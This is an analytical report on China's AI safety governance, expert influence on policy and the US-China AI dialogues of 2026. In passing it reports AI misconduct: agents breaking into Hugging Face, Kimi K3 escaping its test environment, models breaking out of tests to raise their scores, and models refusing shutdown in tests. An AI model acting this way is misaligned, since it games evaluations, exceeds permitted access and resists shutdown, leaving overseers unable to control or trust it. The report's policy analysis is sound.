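Xi gave his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which he had never attended before. His phrase about human control matches the one Xue Lan's committee used in 2021, but the phrase is too common to prove a link, and Xi's speechwriters could have taken it from the government's 2023 initiative. The committee may have been the original source, but no public document shows how the phrase reached Xi.

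### What developers must do and what they choose to do

No Chinese law requires a frontier developer to test a model for catastrophic risk before releasing it. Companies do have to run extensive content tests, under standards that also require them to filter their training data. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that regulators who can enforce these rules could also enforce tests for dangerous capabilities. It suggests copying California, New York and the European Union, which already require frontier companies to publish safety plans.

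The government has had several chances to add such a duty. When the legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it created no new obligations for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260's emergency-response guide of September 2025 did not explicitly address frontier risks. The committee had also dropped the long-term risks when it began turning its chatbot requirements into a national standard. Documents with more force have repeatedly left out loss of control, although it keeps appearing in ones that nobody has to obey.

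The voluntary frameworks may still have some effect. In a state television interview, available in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the latest framework is guidance, but that regulators can judge companies against it. That gives cautious companies a reason to follow it, though less of one if nobody measures whether they do. Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the CAC's technical centres, told state television the same week that China still lacked routine professional testing of the strength of models' safeguards, and for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

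Some of the missing tests exist outside the law. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote a framework with Concordia AI for managing severe risks from frontier models, and a companion report assessed more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. In February 2026 CAICT added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A few months earlier, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, had tested coding models and ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. If it was CAICT, its engineers began testing for loss of control a few months after its policy staff gave it that ranking.

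Companies have also acted on their own. Besides the domestic pledges that 17 companies made, Zhipu AI signed international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In the summer of 2026, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, delayed the release of the downloadable version of its GLM-5.3 model. A Concordia AI researcher knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). By 22 October anyone could download the model.

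Public risk assessments before launch remain unusual. In an October 2026 article about Chinese AI, the Russian computer-security site SecurityLab reported that only 9 of 857 model releases had one. The figure is second-hand, and companies may test models without publishing the results. But Concordia AI's own tests also give cause for concern. According to titles in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk scores had risen severalfold.

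Work on misuse and work on shutdown may have diverged because misuse safeguards help a company avoid trouble with the police, while the company gains little from showing that its model would accept shutdown when no regulator or customer asks for this.

### Did the experts change leaders' minds?

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's group could be influencing China's leadership and laying the ground for regulation. They point to the Politburo's study session in April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, where Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks. Their study is based on dozens of interviews, and people close to the association would have had some interest in presenting it as influential, but the study's conclusion is cautious.

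CnAISDA, a new association with no staff, had only two months to influence the Politburo. Xi had already called for preventing AI's risks in 2018, and the party had promised its supervision system before CnAISDA existed. The launch looks more like a result of leaders' interest in AI safety than a cause of it. The association's founders may have had more influence, since they had been arguing for AI safety for years.

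Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the April session, provides a more direct link. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he warned publicly that July about losing control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. He may well have told the Politburo the same thing three months earlier, but the lecture remains secret, and whoever chose him may already have known his views.

Others see a community that is visible but has little authority. After some of them attended the Shanghai conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese laboratories treat safety largely as compliance and that regulators focus on content. They thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain much traction. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes academic debate as having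 limited influence on policy. No single office is responsible for acting on such proposals. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither China nor the United States has an institution with both the technical capacity and the authority to oversee frontier models.

The two readings are compatible if we distinguish influence over texts from influence over conduct. The 2024 framework is the best evidence of the experts' influence. Its idea of a machine that copies itself and gathers resources to compete with humans for power comes from the international literature on AI risk, and a content regulator is unlikely to have thought of it alone. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Chinese media quickly summarise Western essays on the subject, although they often leave out sensitive topics such as Communist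 Party control. TC260's drafters could therefore have got the idea from foreign writers as well as from Yao or Zeng. Whatever the source, someone with technical knowledge had to write it into the framework, and the CAC had to leave it in.

Foreign incidents explain much of the 2026 wording but can't explain the 2024 wording, because the most serious ones came after it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the limits of its test environment. TC260's description of models that break out of a test to raise their scores closely resembles the July attack. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told the news agency AFP that such incidents, jumps in AI's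 abilities and the automation of AI development had all made the subject a higher priority for Beijing. In May 2026 a speaker on *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an episode of the China and technology podcast ChinaTalk, attributed Beijing's interest mostly to the technology and partly to Chinese groups that had raised the issue with leaders, but thought the leadership had still not made up its mind.

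Diplomacy also played a part. In a second article, China Media Project argues that Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's standing, and that the government promises much more on safety than it does. Bletchley, the Paris summit and CnAISDA's English-only website fit this account. The *People's Daily* article and CAICT's benchmark fit it less well, because they were mainly for Chinese readers and companies. The government would have had little reason to keep strengthening the warning at home if it cared only about its image abroad.

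The state security system is the best-placed rival to the experts. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six principal risks from AI in an essay on 13 September 2026, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A team in California had recently announced that it had used AI to build a program that could have taken over millions of WeChat accounts. None of these concerns requires believing that AI might act against everyone's wishes.

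Chen's concerns are also closer to producing binding rules. In October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with a ban on generating malicious code and limits on tools that search for software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The proposal addresses people using AI as a weapon. Advocates of rules to prevent loss of control have not won a comparable proposal.

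### September 2026 and the call to slow down

Chen's essay appeared in the same week as Framework 3.0 and a public argument over whether to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development, and a researcher leaving the company had warned that self-improving AI could threaten human existence. Rao reports that Beijing dismissed the American calls while issuing its own warnings. The party tabloid *Global Times* called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic.

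In the state television interview about Framework 3.0, the interviewer put it to Wen that American technology leaders wanted a slowdown and had even claimed that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces the question under a heading that China has always given equal weight to safety and development.

Framework 3.0 put innovation first and left testing to companies' judgement. If Chinese leaders had come to believe that frontier AI might soon escape control, they could have required tests before release or offered to slow down if American companies did the same. That they did neither is strong evidence that the experts had not changed the pace of Chinese AI, at least by then.

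China's refusal is weaker evidence about what its leaders believed, because a government that took the danger seriously could also have refused. The appeal came from a company whose model Chen had just described as a threat to China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that China feared "security" might become a tool to restrict its technological development. President Trump also declined, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. A promise to slow down would have been risky for either government without a way to check that the other was slowing down too.

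China's best-known advocates had not publicly asked for what Amodei wanted either. The statements that Yao, Xue and Zeng signed call for international coordination, and a Chinese scientist who demanded that the country's companies slow down alone would be attacking one of the leadership's main economic policies. How many privately favor a unilateral slowdown is unknown. Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that public debate on AI in China is quiet because of political control, not consent, so the absence of open dissent is poor evidence of agreement.

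The experts have put their concerns on the policy agenda, and they have probably shaped official texts more than any of the rival causes would have alone. They have had little effect on companies, whose changes have been mostly voluntary. Singer and colleagues expect a major incident could quickly turn the leadership's attention from promoting AI to managing its risks. He Jiankui's experiment had a similar effect on China's gene-editing rules.

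## Scientific exchange and government talks on AI between China and the West

When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had a way to check whether the other was slowing down. Scientists can do much of the technical work for an agreement before officials negotiate it, though they can't make their governments trust each other.

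Officials first need words that mean the same thing to both sides. Chinese documents use "loss of control" for anything from a software fault to an AI takeover. If the two governments promised to report every loss-of-control incident without defining the term, one might report hundreds of software faults a year and the other none, and each would suspect the other of cheating.

They also need tests that give the same answer in both countries. If a model refuses to shut down 2% of the time, a laboratory that gives the shutdown command ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no refusals and passing the model. With 200 attempts, the chance falls below 2%. Two honest laboratories could therefore disagree about the same model, and an agreement that required only "shutdown testing" would let each country pick the easier test.

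Scientists can also work out how to check that the other side is complying with an agreement, as American seismologists did for nuclear testing in Kazakhstan in 1986. AI training is harder to monitor than nuclear tests because it produces no seismic signal. Inspectors might run agreed tests on a model inside the developer's building without taking a copy away. Researchers from both countries could test this procedure on harmless models long before anyone signed a treaty.

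Exchange also gives each side warning of what the other is thinking. Former American officials argued in July 2026 that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The Americans had received such a warning in 1994, when a Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that China would sign a test ban after a few more tests.

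### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. At each meeting, senior researchers from China and the West agree on a joint statement addressed mainly to governments and AI developers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists five meetings up to April 2026.

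| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action, with developers spending at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency planning, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
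| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety evaluations before release, including some by outsiders |
| London, April 2026 | Joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks and the spread of biological misuse |

The Venice participants came closest to designing an agreement. Each developer would have to show its own government that its systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. An international body would coordinate the national authorities, which would report incidents and draw up contingency plans. Countries could enforce the system by closing their markets to developers that did not comply. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for independent audits and research into verifying developers' safety claims. No foreign inspector would need to see a company's model at first, which makes the plan easier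 for Beijing and Washington to accept, but each government would have to trust the other's regulator.

In London, the scientists warned that on current trends, groups with little technical skill could within a year acquire some of the cyberattack methods that only states have now. China's security ministry already worries about this kind of risk, so the Chinese participants probably found the warning easier to raise at home than one about machines seizing power.

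The same people attend repeatedly. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the second and third. Repeated meetings build trust, but the participants chose to come because they were already worried, so their agreement is poor evidence of what most Chinese AI researchers think.

Scientists at these meetings do get access to officials. On 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue, the city's party secretary, Politburo member Chen Jining, received Hinton and other guests of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, TMTPost reported. But the meeting shows only that the scientists were heard. Chen would have had good reason to welcome a Nobel laureate to the city's main AI event whatever he thought of the warning.

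### Safety reports, Singapore and Wuzhen

Other exchanges involve more countries and require less of them. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a series of reports on the scientific evidence about general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove a finding it disliked.

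China backed the report and the United States declined to, according to Equitable Futures' blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). China's support did not commit it to anything, but Chinese officials and scientists can now cite the report at home without seeming to repeat an American argument. The US refusal matters more for talks between the two governments, because it leaves them without a description of the evidence that both have endorsed.

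*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) came out of a conference in Singapore that used the first safety report to identify research that experts from many countries considered valuable (SCAI, 2025). It sorts the research problems into three groups: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan were among its authors. Xue advises the State Council, so he could take the agreed list to the people who write Chinese policy, though there is no public sign that the State Council has used it.

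The World Internet Conference, which holds its main summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, has a programme on AI safety and governance led by Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. A foreigner working in a forum sponsored by the Chinese state can reach officials who would not attend a meeting in Oxford, but the state decides how far the discussion goes. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Debora Comparin, a standards expert, called for "constructive cooperation" between China and the United States at the November 2026 summit. It also notes that the US government had ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products days before.

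### Expert talks close to government

The talks most like the old Pugwash study groups are smaller and less public than IDAIS. Since 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu Ying founded, has held track 2 talks with American experts on AI and security. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), more than 30 people attended the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official.

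The Dubai participants worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. They used particular cases to compare what each side meant by "loss of control". They also acted out two scenarios, one in which armed groups or criminals threatened national security and one in which an AI system behaved inconsistently. Their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons followed up on an understanding Xi and President Biden had reached in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

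Two other channels focus more on trade. In October 2025 participants in a non-official dialogue on the digital economy discussed AI and semiconductors. Their recommendations to both governments, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), included more communication between the two. In August 2026 Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing for the third round of a track 1.5 dialogue, which mixes officials and outsiders. AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

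### The government talks of 2026

American and Chinese diplomats held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought scepticism about such talks was appropriate, but that Trump was still right to put AI on the agenda when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Its reason was that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

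After Trump's visit, China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI with the US before the White House had formally done so, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US was willing to talk because "we are in the lead". If he meant it, American interest in the talks may depend on staying ahead.

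Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led talks in New York on 20 September. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part, and the two sides discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Six days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

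The two governments described the dialogue in slightly different words. The White House called its subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and said the next exchange would be "by November". The Chinese version used "AI" and "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference does little harm, but a reader of the White House text could reasonably think the talks were about machines smarter than people.

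The incident channel has a more serious gap. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though the two sides also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

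Beijing does not want the American talks to become the main forum. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main forum, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington has shown less interest in the UN. It sent a White House adviser to the UN's AI dialogue in the summer of 2026, and he or she emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. In consultations before the dialogue, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first.

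On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest account of what the Americans wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so the exchange Bessent described did not include shared limits.

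Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him describing the rule in two ways. In one statement it applied to "any military decisions" AI makes, which could include a gun that shoots down drones automatically. In another it applied only to major military operations. Even the narrower version goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement rests on Bessent's account, and he described no way to check it. The rule would also count a soldier who approves an AI's list of targets in a few seconds as human involvement.

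The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in Caixin on 24 November, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue had been due that month. By early December there was no public report that it had taken place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their tariff truce may take up much of the time. Disputes over AI chips are also unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

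### Who negotiates, and what came from the scientists

China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the Beijing summit, China had suggested that Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, lead the AI talks, Reuters reported (Chen). Liao and vice commerce minister Li Chenggang attended the preparatory talks for that summit, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*.

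The negotiators are finance and trade officials. None of the published accounts of the September talks mentions an AI scientist on either side, though advisers may have attended without publicity. Trump did take his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the head of the chip company Nvidia to Beijing in May. Neither the CAC nor CnAISDA appears in the accounts of the negotiations, although CnAISDA exists mainly for talks with foreigners.

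Trade negotiators meet often, and both leaders trust them to make deals. But they can trade AI safety against tariffs or chips, and if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too. Velikhov could advise Gorbachev directly and knew how a seismometer worked. The officials in the 2026 talks have access to the leaders, but it isn't clear who among them can judge a test of an AI model.

The incident channel resembles the incident reporting that the Venice group proposed two years earlier, but without a memo or an unusual phrase linking Bessent to the scientists, this is weak evidence that the expert talks shaped what the governments agreed. A hotline is an obvious idea for two nuclear powers, and policy experts were openly recommending one in May, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*. Bessent himself made the channel his focus in the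 September talks.

The rule on military decisions is even harder to credit to experts. The Dubai group took up AI and nuclear weapons after the Lima understanding, so in that round the governments set the experts' agenda. Earlier rounds may have helped produce the understanding, since the group had already been meeting for five years.

A Chinese commentary on what the November round should cover is a more promising sign of the experts' influence. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, suggested that the two sides first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which behaviour counts as serious loss of control. It suggested they then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report them. The writer had spoken to core participants in the track 2 talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.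 Risk tiers and the meaning of "loss of control" were also the main subjects in Dubai a year earlier, so the experts' agenda has probably reached writers close to the government. The commentary was not an official agenda, however, and neither government has published one.

### The case against exchange

Some critics worry that safety work could help a rival build more dangerous AI. For example, a good test of whether a model can break into a power station could also be used to train a model to do it. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to a model it considered too risky to release, according to Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump Xi meeting*. The two sides can reduce the danger by sharing test methods but not the questions, or by practising on old models. Some leakage is still likely, and a Chinese official could make the same complaint about American visitors, since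 former US officials openly recommend the talks as a way to learn about China. The Cox Report also showed that cooperation can collapse over largely unrelated espionage.

A second complaint is that the talks are mostly publicity. Xi can look responsible by repeating that humans should control AI, while no law requires Chinese companies to test whether their systems stay under human control. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, made the same point about human control to the Asia Society's co-chair, John Thornton, and Xinhua reported it in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). American officials benefit too, because a dialogue lets them appear to be managing a danger without regulating their own companies. The complaint is fair about the government talks so far. It applies less to the scientists' meetings, because a statement signed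 by Chinese academicians makes the subject safer for their younger colleagues to work on.

False assurance is a greater danger. In 1988 Soviet physicians persuaded a capable American scientist that tainted meat had caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. A Chinese or American researcher could just as sincerely tell foreign colleagues that a company's models were safe if the company had not told the researcher otherwise. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) raised the question of whether either government could trust the other to follow any rules they agreed on.

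The incident channel could make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other country has a 10% chance each year of a serious AI accident. If its government would report half of such accidents, a year without a report lowers the chance that one has happened to about 5%. If it would report only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. Officials who took silence as good news would be wrong in the second case, and they cannot know which case they are in. Silence would be more informative if the governments agreed on a list of incidents to report, with deadlines and some independent way to detect them.

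Chinese participants take risks that their foreign colleagues don't. Officials put the bioethicist Lei Ruipeng under heavy pressure after a foreign headline embarrassed them, and someone who discusses a Chinese company's safety failures abroad could fare worse. The joint statements don't single out any government, which partly protects the signatories. Foreign organisers can help by letting Chinese colleagues decide what to publish and under whose name. But these protections also keep the most useful information, such as which company's model misbehaved, out of the statements.

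### Travel, visas and money

The United States and China have both made it harder for their researchers to meet. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. In 2022 Congress excluded members of foreign recruitment programmes it considers malign, many of them Chinese, from federally funded research. When the two countries renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

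The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. American and Chinese colleagues who speak frankly to each other should therefore assume that officials may hear about it.

The meeting venues fit these restrictions. None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States, and the Tsinghua centre met its American counterparts in Dubai. Zhang Ya-Qin and Yao attended the London meeting in April 2026, so senior Chinese scientists could still travel to Europe. The students and engineers who run the tests have less standing and probably find it harder to travel.

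In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. The tighter rules could make it harder for Chinese and foreign teams to run the same test on the same machines in joint experiments, although most safety tests need far less computing power than training a model.

### What the two sides can safely discuss

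*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages to find risks that worry both countries and methods that both favour. The overlap is greatest on subjects such as algorithmic transparency, system reliability, and involving companies, researchers and the public in governance.

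Similar wording can hide a disagreement, as the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", shows. Chinese and American officials may both want transparent algorithms, but one side may mean that users should understand a decision and the other that regulators should see the code. The comparison is more useful as a list of subjects that officials from both countries could start discussing without departing from their own government's policy.

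*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges research topics by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to sabotage the other. It finds research on verification and shared procedures well suited to cooperation by these criteria. Much of this research involves checking and measuring models, which doesn't require either side to reveal how it builds its best ones.

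These are also the subjects that the government talks most need to cover. In his Caixin article, Abiri proposed that the next discussion cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Scientists could supply much of the answer, including how many shutdown tests a model must pass. Each government would still have to decide to make companies hold back models that fail, and so far neither has offered to.
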